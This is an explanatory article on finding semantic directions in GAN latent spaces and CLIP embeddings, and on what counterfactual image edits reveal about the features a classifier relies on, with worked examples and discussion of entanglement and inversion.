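# Semantic directions in CLIP and GAN latent spaces, and what counterfactual image edits show about the features a classifier uses

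## Latent spaces, CLIP and counterfactual images: the background

A counterfactual image is an edited version of a picture, made to find out how an image classifier's output would change if one thing in the picture were different. For example, a researcher might take a photograph to which a cat/dog classifier assigns a high probability of "cat", enlarge the animal's pupils while changing as little else as possible, and find that the probability falls by 10%. This example comes from *Explaining in Style* (2021), which introduced StylEx, a system for explaining classifiers through such edits. The 10% figure is illustrative, but *Introducing StylEx* (Lang and Mosseri, 2022) reports that slit-like pupils were among the attributes StylEx identified for a real cat/dog classifier.

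How much the edit shows about the classifier depends on how the software made it. The score may have dropped because the classifier uses pupil size and treats wide pupils as a sign of a dog. But the software may also have darkened the eyes or blurred the fur around them, and those changes may have caused the drop. Even if the pupils were responsible, the edited picture came from an image generator and may differ in many small ways from any photograph of a real wide-eyed cat.

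### Image generators and their latent spaces

Many of these edits rely on a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a design that Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced. A GAN consists of two neural networks with opposed training goals. The generator G turns a vector of random numbers z into an image G(z). The discriminator D receives an image x and returns D(x), the probability that x came from the training data and not from the generator. Both networks train on a single quantity:

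min_G max_D V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The left-hand average is over real images and the right-hand one is over generated images. Training adjusts D to raise V, which pushes its outputs toward 1 for real images and toward 0 for generated ones. It adjusts G to lower V, which pushes G to produce images that D scores as real. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that with unlimited capacity the game has a unique solution, in which the generator reproduces the distribution of the training data and D returns ½ everywhere, but this guarantee does not extend to real networks.

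After training, the important part is the generator, a function that maps vectors to images. The space of those vectors is its latent space, and a single vector is a latent code. The formula does not require any coordinate of the code to correspond to something a person would name, such as hair colour or pupil size. Whether one does depends largely on the architecture. Most work on semantic editing has used StyleGAN and its successor, StyleGAN2. StyleGAN has a chain of latent spaces, conventionally called Z, W, W+ and S.

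A code z in the latent space Z holds 512 random numbers, typically drawn from a normal distribution. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, explain why separate features are hard to find in Z. Codes in Z have to produce each combination of features about as often as the training data contain it. If the data contain no long-haired men, no region of Z may produce them, so the lines along which masculinity and hair length vary have to bend around the gap. A straight step towards longer hair will then change other features too, which is called entanglement. StyleGAN therefore passes z through an eight-layer mapping network, which outputs a second vector w, also of 512 numbers. The space W of these vectors does not have to follow any fixed distribution, so training can straighten out much of the bending.

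The vector w then controls 18 layers of the network that generates the image, two for each resolution from 4×4 up to 1024×1024 pixels. To see what each layer governs, Karras and colleagues generated faces using the settings of some layers from face B and the rest from face A. Copying the coarsest layers transferred B's pose, face shape, general hair style and eyeglasses. Copying the middle layers transferred smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open, and copying the finest layers transferred mainly the colour scheme and surface microstructure.

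Normally all 18 layers receive the same w. If each layer receives its own, the code has 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers, and the space of these codes is called W+. Its main use is inversion, the search for a latent code that makes the generator reproduce a given real photograph. Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019), in *Image2StyleGAN*, start from an initial code and adjust it step by step to reduce the difference between the generated picture and the photograph, both pixel by pixel and in the features of a separate vision network. They could not get reasonable results in Z or W, but in W+ a generator trained only on human faces could reproduce even cats and cars, though less faithfully. Reconstructed faces were very close to the photographs but slightly smoothed, with minor details missing. A classifier may therefore score the reconstruction differently from the photograph even before any edit, so the edited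 picture should be compared with the unedited reconstruction.

StyleSpace, or S, consists of the style values that a learned transformation computes from w for each layer of the generator. Each layer works on a stack of channels (feature maps), which are grids of activations that each respond to some pattern across the image. In StyleGAN2 (Karras, Laine and colleagues, 2019, *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*), each channel has one style value, which multiplies all the convolution weights that act on that channel. The layer then rescales its weights so that its outputs keep roughly the same spread, so a style value sets how much one channel counts relative to the others in its layer. A StyleGAN2 that produces 1024×1024 images has 9,088 style values, 6,048 for feature maps and 3,040 for the blocks that convert them into colours.

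Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, measured how well the spaces separate features. They sampled 500,000 codes from a face generator, labelled the resulting pictures with 40 pretrained classifiers for attributes such as grey hair, smiling and lipstick, and kept the 31 attributes that were common enough to study. Their disentanglement score reaches its maximum of 1 when each coordinate captures at most one attribute. Z scored 0.31, W 0.54 and S 0.75. In a separate comparison on other images, W+ scored 0.54 and S 0.63, probably because a coordinate of W+ affects all the style values of a layer, whereas a coordinate of S affects a single channel. S is clearly the best of the four, but 0.75 is some way short of 1, and the score does not register changes to anything outside the listed attributes.

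### CLIP and cosine similarity

CLIP takes in an image and returns a vector, the reverse of what a generator does. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*) trained CLIP at OpenAI on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. It has one encoder for images and one for text. Each ends in a linear projection into a shared space, and the model then scales each embedding to length 1.

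CLIP's training is contrastive: from a batch of N pairs, the model computes the similarity of every image to every text, giving an N × N table with the true pairs on the diagonal. The loss rewards high similarity on the diagonal and low similarity in the other N² − N cells, so the model has to match each image to its own text among the N, and each text to its own image. Radford and colleagues used a batch size of 32,768, which gives a table of over a billion cells. They had first tried training a model to predict the words of the caption, but gave that up because it learned far more slowly. The contrastive task probably favours features that help tell one caption from thousands of others, and gives less weight to things that captions seldom mention, which probably include pupil size.

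The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the embedding of a photograph is (0.8, 0.6), that of "a photo of a cat" is (0.6, 0.8) and that of "a photo of a dog" is (1, 0). All three have length 1, so the cosine is the sum of the products of their coordinates. For the cat text it is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, and for the dog text it is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.80. Doubling the photograph's vector to (1.6, 1.2) would not change either cosine. In *StyleCLIP*, a paper on editing images by text instruction, Patashnik, Wu and colleagues (2021) conclude from this that only the direction of a CLIP embedding carries meaning.

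The example above is a small case of zero-shot classification, in which CLIP sorts images into classes for which it has had no labelled training examples. The user writes one text per class, CLIP embeds the texts and the image, and a softmax turns the scaled cosines into probabilities. With a scaling factor of about 14, the value at which CLIP's training began, the cosines above give "cat" a probability of roughly 91%. With a factor of 100, the largest that Radford and colleagues allowed, the probability of "dog" drops to about one in nine million. A slight turn of the embedding can therefore change the output greatly. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark of labelled photographs, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% zero-shot accuracy, which matches an earlier network trained on the benchmark's 1.28 million labelled images. CLIP did poorly on counting objects, judging the distance to the nearest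 car and detecting tumours in lymph nodes, so its embedding is a less promising guide to medical features than to hair styles.

In counterfactual image experiments, CLIP can be the target classifier (the model whose decisions the edits are meant to explain), or it can help find the edits, since it connects words with pictures. That connection is looser than you might expect from a shared space, because image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of it (the modality gap).

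### Semantic directions

Patashnik and colleagues write an edit as

G(s + αΔs)

In the edited picture G(s + αΔs), G is the generator, s is the style code of the original picture, and Δs is a vector of the same size as s. Δs is a semantic direction if the edited picture differs from G(s) mainly in one recognisable property. The number α sets the strength of the edit. At α = 0 the picture is unchanged, larger values push the property further, and negative values push it the opposite way. For example, if s = (1.0, −0.4, 2.0), Δs = (0, 1, 0) and α = 3, the new code is (1.0, 2.6, 2.0), so only the second coordinate changes.

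Doubling α doubles the step in latent space but may not double the visible change, because the generator is nonlinear. StyleGAN2's training reduces this problem with a penalty that encourages steps of equal size in W to produce changes of equal size in the image, but the penalty does not confine those changes to one property. In an early edit, Abdal and colleagues took the difference between the codes of a neutral and a smiling face of the same person and added a multiple of it to another person's code, which made that person smile. They had to set the smaller components of the difference to zero to keep out noise, for example from the background. Two photographs of one person never differ in the smile alone, so the subtraction includes all their other differences too. An edit's spillover is any change it makes besides the intended one.

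The same addition is possible with a CLIP embedding, but CLIP has no generator, so turning the shifted embedding into an image requires a separate method.

### Counterfactual explanations, heat maps and adversarial examples

The idea of explaining an automated decision by a counterfactual owes much to *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). In the paper's example, an applicant who earned £30,000 was refused a loan, but would have got it with an income of £45,000. The paper defines a counterfactual explanation as a statement that a model returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another if those values had been different "and all other variables had remained constant". Ideally, the counterfactual changes as little as possible. This kind of explanation can be given without looking inside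 the model.

Unlike a loan application, which has a field for income, a photograph has only pixels and no field for a feature such as pupil size. The generator's style coordinates can serve as the missing variables.

Heat maps are an older and more common way of explaining image classifiers. They colour the regions of a picture that contributed most to the decision, which for the cat might be the eyes. Lang and Mosseri point out that a heat map does not show which property of a region matters, such as its colour or shape, and *Explaining in Style* adds that a property such as size or colour may have no particular location to highlight. A heat map also does not show how the region would have to change for the classifier to decide differently. An edited image shows both the property that matters and the change needed, provided that a viewer can tell what has changed.

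That proviso separates counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples, inputs with tiny alterations that make a classifier go wrong although a person sees no relevant change. The mathematics does not separate them. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, notes that both can come from the same optimisation problem:

minimise over x′: d(x, x′) + λ d′(f(x′), y)

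where x is the original input, x′ the altered one, f the model and y the desired output. One term keeps x′ close to x, the other pulls the output towards y, and λ sets the balance. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, went on to identify conditions under which popular methods of the two kinds are equivalent.

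Researchers disagree about how counterfactuals differ from adversarial examples. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) argue that the two are formally equivalent and differ only in what the change means to a human being. Freiesleben thinks they also differ formally. An adversarial example must be misclassified, but a counterfactual need not be, and a counterfactual must be as close as possible to the original, while an adversarial example has more leeway. The cat example makes misclassification an awkward test. A cat with wide pupils is still a cat, so if the edit went far enough to produce the answer "dog", the answer would be wrong, but the edit would still explain something about the classifier. Browne and Swift's criterion seems more useful for finding out which features a classifier uses.

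Adversarial examples can reveal something about the classifier. Freiesleben reports a view from Ilyas and co-workers that these examples arise because the training data contain patterns that predict the label well but that people do not use. If so, an adversarial change may involve a feature the model does rely on, but one that has no name to use in an explanation. Such patterns would also be a problem for image edits, since a generator could introduce one along with the wide pupils, and the viewer would attribute the classifier's response to the pupils.

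### Intervention, causal reliance and three claims

Intervening on a feature means setting it to a chosen value while keeping everything else fixed, then observing what changes. A classifier relies causally on a feature if such an intervention changes its output. Comparing its scores for photos of cats with wide and narrow pupils is not an intervention, because the two groups will also differ in lighting, breed and much else. In latent editing, the researcher sets a style coordinate, which changes pupil size along with anything else the coordinate controls, so a change in the classifier's output may not be due to pupil size.

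Such an experiment can support three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that the classifier gives different outputs for the original and edited images. Anyone can verify this by running the classifier on both, and it holds no matter how clumsy the edit was.

A stronger claim is that a named feature caused the change, for example that the score fell because the pupils grew. This claim of causal reliance needs evidence about the edit as well as the classifier. The evidence must show that the edit changed the pupils and that its spillover into other features does not account for the fall.

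The most ambitious claim is that the same would hold outside the set of generated pictures, either for real images or for the world itself. For real images, this would mean that the classifier also gives lower "cat" scores to photographs of cats whose pupils are wide. A claim about the world is different, because a counterfactual explanation describes what a model has learned, which need not be true, as Wachter and colleagues stress. Lang and Mosseri likewise write that StylEx "explains a classifier, not reality". The strongest attribute that StylEx found for a classifier of perceived age was glasses, but putting on glasses does not make a person older. To say what else would have been different about a person or an animal if one feature had been different, we need an account of what causes the features. A structural causal model gives such an account, using equations to state how each variable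 depends on its causes. A GAN trained on photographs can produce realistic pictures without containing such an account.

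## Finding directions in a GAN's latent space

A random step through a GAN's latent space usually changes several things in the picture at once. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space* (Voynov and Babenko, 2020) shows this with a generator of handwritten digits. To change only one property, such as hair colour, a researcher needs a way to find better directions. The standard methods date from 2020 and 2021, and they differ mainly in whether a person names the property before or after the search.

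### Directions learned from labelled images

Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, chose five properties of faces in advance: pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. They generated 500,000 faces from random codes and scored each face for these properties with a predictor trained on labelled photographs. For each property they kept only the 10,000 codes with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest, because the predictor could be wrong about ambiguous faces, such as middle-aged ones. They then trained a linear support vector machine on 70% of these codes to find a flat boundary (a hyperplane) between the two groups. The semantic direction is the unit vector n perpendicular to this boundary, and adding αn to a code moves it straight towards the side with, say, glasses.

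The method assumes that a property's score grows in proportion to nᵀz, the signed distance of the code z from the boundary. For PGGAN, an older generator in which the code enters only the first layer, the boundaries classified over 95% of the held-out extreme codes correctly, but accuracy on the 480,000 less clear-cut codes was reported only as "over 75%". The assumption also fails over long distances. Fewer than one random code in a million lies more than five units from a given boundary, and when Shen and colleagues moved codes too far from it, the faces stopped looking like the same person.

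The directions for two properties may overlap. To edit the first property while holding the second fixed, Shen and colleagues subtract the overlap:

n₁′ = n₁ − (n₁ᵀn₂) n₂

Suppose the latent space has two dimensions, the glasses direction n₁ is (0.8, 0.6) and the age direction n₂ is (1, 0). Then n₁ᵀn₂ = 0.8, so if each score equals the distance from its boundary, a step of length 1 towards glasses also raises the age score by 0.8. The projected direction is (0.8, 0.6) − 0.8 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.6), and moving along it does not change the age score. However, a step of length 1 along this direction raises the glasses score by only 0.6, so the same change in glasses takes a step 1.67 times as long, which brings the code closer to the range where faces lose their identity.

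In Shen and colleagues' examples, projection let them add glasses without making the person older. But projection can only remove overlap with properties that have a direction to subtract. When they edited gender while holding glasses and age fixed, the hair in one picture merged with the background, and they had no background predictor to prevent this. Each additional property requires another classifier, and the method cannot be used to find properties that nobody thought to label.

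### Directions found without labels

In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) find directions first and name them afterwards. They sample a million codes w from StyleGAN's space W and run principal component analysis (PCA) on them, which takes about two minutes on a desktop computer. PCA returns perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the codes vary along each. An edit is w′ = w + Vx, where the columns of the matrix V are these directions and each entry of x sets how far to move along one of them. The first 100 of the 512 components accounted for 85% of the variance in a face generator, and changes of viewpoint and layout were confined to about the first 20.

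A direction of large variation may still combine several properties. For faces, the second component turned the head and changed apparent gender together. Härkönen and colleagues could often improve such a component by applying it to only some of the generator's layers. When they applied the second component to only the first three layers, it produced a relatively pure head rotation. A user has to find these combinations of components and layers by moving sliders and looking at the results, and then name them. Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, confirmed that GANSpace edits can be highly entangled. They got cleaner edits by replacing PCA with independent component analysis, which looks for components that are statistically independent, not just uncorrelated.

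Even the sampling turns out to be unnecessary. Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, introduced SeFa, which works from the generator's weights alone. The first operation on a code z has the form y = Az + b, where A is a matrix of learned weights. If z moves by αn, then y moves by αAn, whatever the starting image. A direction for which An is zero therefore changes nothing, and Shen and Zhou look for the directions that change y most:

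maximise ‖An‖², subject to ‖n‖ = 1

The solutions are the eigenvectors of AᵀA, which satisfy AᵀAn = λn, and SeFa keeps those with the largest eigenvalues λ. If A stretches the first coordinate of a two-dimensional code by a factor of 3 and leaves the second unchanged, the eigenvalues are 9 and 1, and SeFa ranks the direction (1, 0) first. For StyleGAN, A is the transformation from the latent code to the style values, stacked over the layers the user wants to study. The computation takes less than a second.

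*OptGAN* (2022) points out that this is approximately PCA on the weights, whereas GANSpace performs PCA on sampled codes. SeFa has the same bias towards large variations. Shen and Zhou found no separate direction for eyeglasses because, they argue, glasses alter too little of the image to produce a large eigenvalue. Both methods will probably miss a small detail, even if a classifier responds to it.

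Voynov and Babenko search for directions that are easy to tell apart. They begin with a matrix A (unrelated to SeFa's) whose K columns are candidate directions. At each training step they draw a random code z, a random column k and a random shift ε between −6 and 6. The generator makes one picture from z and another from the code shifted by ε along column k. A second network, the reconstructor, receives the two pictures and has to estimate k and ε. Training adjusts the columns and the reconstructor together, leaving the generator fixed, to minimise

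E[L_cl(k, k̂) + 0.25 · L_r(ε, ε̂)]

where k̂ and ε̂ are the reconstructor's estimates, L_cl penalises a wrong choice of column and L_r the error in the size of the shift. Since the columns themselves can change, they drift towards transformations that the reconstructor does not confuse. Without the second term, training may produce directions that turn every image into the same one. On BigGAN, a generator trained on many kinds of object, the method found a direction that whitens the background and leaves the object untouched, which few people would have thought to label in advance.

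Directions that are easy to tell apart can still be hard to interpret. Eleven assessors judged whether each direction had a consistent effect and changed a single, easily interpreted factor. For handwritten digits, 47% of the judgements on learned directions were positive, compared with 6% for random ones. For celebrity faces, the figures were 30% and 29%, even though the reconstructor identified 90% of the learned shifts and only 60% of the random ones. Two directions that mix age, hair and lighting differently may be easy to tell apart without either being useful as an explanation.

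Each direction these methods find still needs a label describing what it does. *CLIP2StyleGAN* (2021) uses CLIP to choose a word for each direction. But a label that fits some images may not fit others. The direction that Härkönen and colleagues called "wrinkles" aged adult faces but had no significant effect on a child's face, and their makeup direction had little effect on male faces.

### Single style coordinates

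A simpler approach is to change a single coordinate. As the comparison of latent spaces showed, each coordinate of StyleSpace (S) is less likely than those of Z or W to affect several attributes. Wu and colleagues also measured whether a single coordinate is enough to control each attribute, which they call completeness. On a scale up to 1, Z scored 0.21, W 0.57 and S 0.87. When they trained models to predict the attributes from the codes, accuracy was nearly the same for W (0.97) as for S (0.99). W therefore contains almost as much information about the attributes as S, but spreads it over more coordinates.

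Wu and colleagues looked for style channels with a local effect. They computed which parts of a picture change when a channel's value changes slightly, and compared those parts with a segmentation of the picture into regions such as hair and mouth. They repeated this for 1,000 generated images and kept the channels that affected the same region in most of them. In the face generator, 1,871 of the 6,048 feature-map channels (31%) passed, compared with 15% for cars and 8% for bedrooms. Four channels for the ear included separate controls for its visibility, its shape and the presence of an earring. A channel can be localised without being meaningful. Of the ten most localised channels in each facial region, the researchers judged between four and ten to control a meaningful attribute, a count they acknowledge is subjective.

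Wu and colleagues can also search for a named attribute, using 10 to 30 example images that have it and none that lack it. They express each style value as a number of standard deviations from its average over all generated images. They then divide the examples' average deviation by its spread across the examples:

θ = |mean deviation| / standard deviation of the deviations

If one channel is on average 3 standard deviations above its mean in grey-haired faces, with a spread of 0.5, its θ is 3 / 0.5 = 6. If another has the same average deviation but a spread of 3, its θ is 1, so the first is the better candidate for controlling grey hair. Using 1,000 examples per attribute and a visual check of the top 30 channels, Wu and colleagues found at least one single-channel control for 16 of 26 attributes. They found none for "young", "chubby" or "high cheekbones", among others. They did find separate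 channels for wrinkles, glasses and grey hair, which suggests that the generator represents youth through several signs of age rather than through a single control.

Wu and colleagues introduced a measure called Attribute Dependency to compare spillover between methods. They edit images until a classifier's score for the target attribute has moved by a fixed amount, then measure how far the scores for the other attributes have moved, in standard deviations. For gender, grey hair and lipstick, their single channels had less spillover than the directions from InterFaceGAN or GANSpace at every edit strength. For example, InterFaceGAN's grey-hair direction also added wrinkles, and GANSpace's lipstick direction lightened the face.

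The measure depends on the classifiers that supply the scores. Wu and colleagues found that a lipstick classifier may not detect lipstick on a man, because the correlation between lipstick and gender influenced its training. They therefore measured how much the scores changed, regardless of which side of the threshold they fell on. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Like the disentanglement score, the measure also misses any attribute that has no classifier. Even so, style coordinates became the usual starting point for explaining classifiers mainly because of their low spillover. StylEx's search procedure, AttFind, picks coordinates by their effect on the target classifier.

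### Why directions entangle

A generator that reproduces its training data well also reproduces the correlations in it. In PGGAN's training set of celebrity photographs, older people and men were more likely to wear glasses. Shen and colleagues found nearly the same correlations in the generated faces, and the boundaries for gender, age and glasses overlapped accordingly. This overlap is expected, because if most faces with glasses belong to older men, a boundary that also depends on age and masculinity will separate faces with glasses from those without better than one that depends on glasses alone.

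Shen and Zhou moved the latent codes of 2,000 generated faces along directions from each method. The table gives the average change in each attribute score, with positive values meaning more male, older or more likely to be wearing glasses.

| Direction | Gender | Age | Glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterFaceGAN, gender | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| InterFaceGAN, age | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| InterFaceGAN, glasses | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
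| SeFa, gender | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| SeFa, age | −0.25 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| SeFa, glasses | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.09 |

InterFaceGAN's glasses direction changed the gender score more than the glasses score, so a classifier's response to that edit would not reliably show that it had responded to the glasses. SeFa's entry for glasses is identical to its entry for gender because it found no direction closer to glasses. Some of the spillover in the table may come from the predictor, which was trained on celebrity photographs with similar correlations and might score a face as more masculine because it has glasses. The predictor is unlikely to account for all of the spillover, because the examples that Shen and colleagues print show faces visibly changing age and gender as the glasses appear.

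Different training data produce different entanglements. Smiling and gender were uncorrelated in the celebrity photographs but correlated in FF-HQ, the more varied set of faces used to train StyleGAN. Härkönen and colleagues found that making a car look sportier tended to put it on an open road, while family cars appeared in woods or city streets, plausibly because advertisers photograph cars in those settings. They also found that turning a dog's head often opened its mouth.

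### Orthogonal directions and independent changes

Projection makes two directions orthogonal, but this does not guarantee that they control separate properties. It would if every attribute score were a linear function of the code, with the attribute's own direction as its normal. Moving along n₁ would then change the second score in proportion to n₁ᵀn₂, which is zero. But generators are nonlinear, and a linear boundary only approximates where an attribute changes.

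Suppose that in a two-dimensional latent space the glasses score is x and the age score is y + 0.5x². At x = 0, the glasses score increases fastest along (1, 0) and the age score along (0, 1). A linear fit will find the same two directions if the codes are spread evenly on both sides of x = 0. Yet moving along the glasses direction from (0, 0) to (2, 0) raises the age score from 0 to 2. Projection cannot prevent this, because the two directions are already orthogonal.

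Something like this seems to happen in StyleGAN. Shen and colleagues found that almost all of the boundaries in W were already orthogonal, so projection barely changed them. Age and glasses still remained entangled. SeFa's directions are orthogonal by construction, both before and after the first transformation, but its gender direction still raised the age score by 0.46.

Statistical independence between components also doesn't ensure that each one controls a single visible property. Härkönen and colleagues note that PCA removes correlation without guaranteeing independence, so they measured the dependence that remained. Pairs of components shared at most 0.3 bits of information, while each component carried 6.9 to 8.7 bits, so they were very nearly independent. Yet one component combined head rotation with gender.

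The directions that people find meaningful also need not be orthogonal. *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods* (2022) gives this as its reason for using Voynov and Babenko's method, which can also work with non-orthogonal directions. Checking that an edit is clean requires looking at the edited images, across many starting points and at the strength used in the experiment.

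### Starting from a real photograph

All of these directions apply to latent codes, so editing a photograph requires first finding a code for it, which is called inversion. Wu and colleagues inverted real faces by optimisation in W, W+ and S. Reconstruction was most accurate in S, then W+, then W, but the same edits looked most natural in W, then W+, then S. Optimisation in S can adjust thousands of style values separately, so it can match a photograph with a combination that the generator never produces from a random code. The directions come from ordinary codes and may not have their usual effect on such a combination.

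*Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* (2021) describes this as a trade-off between distortion (how far the reconstruction departs from the photograph), realism and editability. It trains an encoder, a network that computes the code in a single pass, to return codes close to W. Shen and colleagues report that their encoder took less than 0.1 seconds per image, while optimisation took about three minutes but preserved identity and facial detail better. Wu and colleagues combined the two, starting from the encoder's code and running 50 steps of optimisation instead of the usual few thousand. *Cycle Encoding of a StyleGAN Encoder for Improved Reconstruction and Editability* (2022) reports that additional optimisation steps reduced distortion but made the result harder to edit, probably through overfitting to the one image.

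*Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images* (2021) avoids some of the trade-off by adjusting the generator. The method first finds an approximate code for the photograph, then holds that code fixed and fine-tunes the generator's weights until the output matches. Researchers can then edit the picture with existing directions. The reconstruction is closer, but each photograph, or small set of photographs, has its own version of the generator. A researcher comparing a classifier's responses across many people has to consider whether a direction still has the same effect in each version.

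### What has changed since

Entanglement persists in StyleGAN2 despite several rounds of improvement. *Training-Free Disentangled Text-Guided Image Editing via Sparse Latent Constraints* (2025) examines an existing editor that changes faces according to text instructions. When told to add bangs to a man's face, the editor also significantly changed the layers associated with gender and facial structure and those associated with makeup. The paper attributes these unwanted changes to a strong bias towards women in the data, and tries to prevent them by limiting how many parts of the latent code an edit may change.

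Much of the newer work has moved to diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise over many steps. They produce better images than GANs, but according to *LatentGandr* (2026) their latent directions still align less well with recognisable attributes. *SCALEX* (2025) traces this to the repeated steps and the multiple inputs that steer them, and notes that a person still has to inspect and name the directions found by PCA and similar methods.

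Several of the methods from 2020 have reappeared in this setting. *Self-Attention Decomposition For Training Free Diffusion Editing* (2025) computes eigenvectors from the weights of a diffusion model's self-attention layers, which relate parts of the image to one another. Like SeFa, it needs no sampled images, and it found directions for age, gender and smiling in faces. *ELROND* (2026) generates different images from the same text prompt and uses gradients to trace their differences back to one word of the prompt. It separates these gradients into directions with PCA or a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each input using a few features from a large set.

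*Attribute Token Arithmetic* (2026) learns directions for visual autoregressive models, which build an image by predicting a sequence of tokens. Each direction runs from the average code for a text prompt to the code of one image, so a single image is enough to define it. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) credits StyleSpace with fine-grained controls but says that inversion and the fixed generator limit their use with real images. It aims to transfer disentangled controls of this kind to the internal features of a diffusion model.

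## Finding directions in CLIP's embedding space

Directions in CLIP's embedding space are easier to name than those in a GAN's latent space, because CLIP embeds text as well as images. Researchers get directions from pairs of texts, two groups of images, the main axes of variation in a sample, or a dictionary of concepts.

### Differences between texts and between groups of images

The cheapest method needs no images at all. A researcher embeds a source text such as "a car" and a target text such as "a sports car", then subtracts the first embedding from the second. A single phrasing can bring in accidents of wording, so Patashnik and colleagues put both texts into many sentence templates and average the results:

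Δt = norm(Σₖ f(pₖ(target))) − norm(Σₖ f(pₖ(source)))

Here f is the text encoder, pₖ is the k-th template, and norm scales a vector to length 1. Suppose "a photo of a car" has the embedding (0.8, 0, 0.6) and "a drawing of a car" has (0.8, 0, −0.6), while both templates give (0.6, 0.8, 0) for "sports car". With the photo template alone, the difference is (−0.2, 0.8, −0.6), whose last coordinate comes from the template's wording. Averaging the two car vectors removes that coordinate and gives (0.8, 0, 0), which norm scales to (1, 0, 0). The "sports car" vector stays the same, so Δt = (−0.4, 0.8, 0).

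The choice of source text still matters. *DeltaEdit* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) trained a network that turns such differences into edits of StyleGAN faces, and compared wordings without averaging over templates. With "face" as the source and "face with bangs" as the target, the edit mostly added bangs. When the target named only the attribute, other features changed too, and when the source was an unrelated word such as "church", the edit failed. With "face is sad" as the source, the edit added bangs but also made the face happier, because subtracting a text moves the image away from everything the text describes.

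If labelled images are available, the direction can be a difference of means:

d = mean(x with the feature) − mean(x without it)

where each x is an image embedding. Averaging removes details that vary at random within the groups, but it preserves any systematic difference between them. If 80% of the faces with glasses are men and 40% of the faces without, and the two features contribute additively to the embedding, then d equals the glasses direction plus 0.4 times the direction from women to men. Balancing the groups by gender removes that term, but only for features that someone has labelled. A text difference has a similar weakness that is harder to correct, since "sports car" may carry associations with bright paint or open roads from the captions CLIP was trained on.

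### Principal components

Principal component analysis, which Härkönen and colleagues applied to GAN codes, also works on embeddings and needs neither texts nor labels. Its first component is the unit vector v that maximises

(1/n) Σᵢ (vᵀ(xᵢ − μ))²

where μ is the mean of the n embeddings. *CLIP2StyleGAN* applies this to the CLIP embeddings of 70,000 photographs of faces. Their mean was closest to words such as "person" and "headshot", which describe every picture in the set, so subtracting it leaves the differences between faces. For each component, the method discards images that do not lie on its positive side, ranks the rest, and averages the top 100 to get a target for the edit. It then searches for words whose text embedding points the same way. If the words differ in meaning, for instance because a component mixes age with expression, the method splits the direction. This check can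 only catch mixtures that CLIP's vocabulary expresses.

Components with high variance tend to capture broad differences. In *LiteEmbed*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2026) ran the analysis on text embeddings of animals, vehicles and foods. Along the first component, a British Shorthair cat and an SUV were much further apart than two breeds of cat. Along the fourth, differences between breeds dominated and the broad categories were closer together. The evidence consists of plots for selected pairs, but it fits Shen and Zhou's finding that a method that ranked directions in GANs by size missed eyeglasses, a small feature. A direction for pupil size would probably not be among the first few components either.

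Agarwal and colleagues also show that an embedding can do well on a test and still lose its meaning. CLIP never recognised pictures of anarsa, an Indian sweet, so they adjusted the input vector for its name until the resulting text embedding matched a few photographs. This raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, but the embedding's highest cosine similarity with any other CLIP text embedding fell from about 0.93 to 0.29, and its nearest neighbours became savoury snacks that look like anarsa. The researchers largely corrected this by keeping the embedding close to related sweets along the coarse components and away from lookalikes along the fine ones.

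### Sparse dictionaries

SpLiCE, which *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) introduced, describes an image embedding as a weighted sum of a few words. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) gives the objective as

minimise over c: ‖a − Dc‖² + λ‖c‖₁

where a is the image embedding, the columns of D are CLIP's text embeddings of the vocabulary, and c holds one weight per word. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second is λ times the sum of the absolute weights, and it sets most of them to zero. To see why, suppose the word vectors were at right angles. Each weight would then be the image's projection onto the word, shrunk towards zero by λ/2. With λ = 0.2, projections of 0.8, 0.59 and 0.05 would become weights of 0.7, 0.49 and 0. Real word vectors overlap, so a solver has to find the weights jointly, and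 near-synonyms compete for the same part of the embedding. Each column of D is also a candidate direction for an edit.

A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary from the embeddings. A common version computes

z = ReLU(Wₑx + b), x̂ = W_d z + b′

and trains the matrices and offsets to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the columns of W_d are the directions. They can represent things that have no word, but someone then has to work out what each one stands for.

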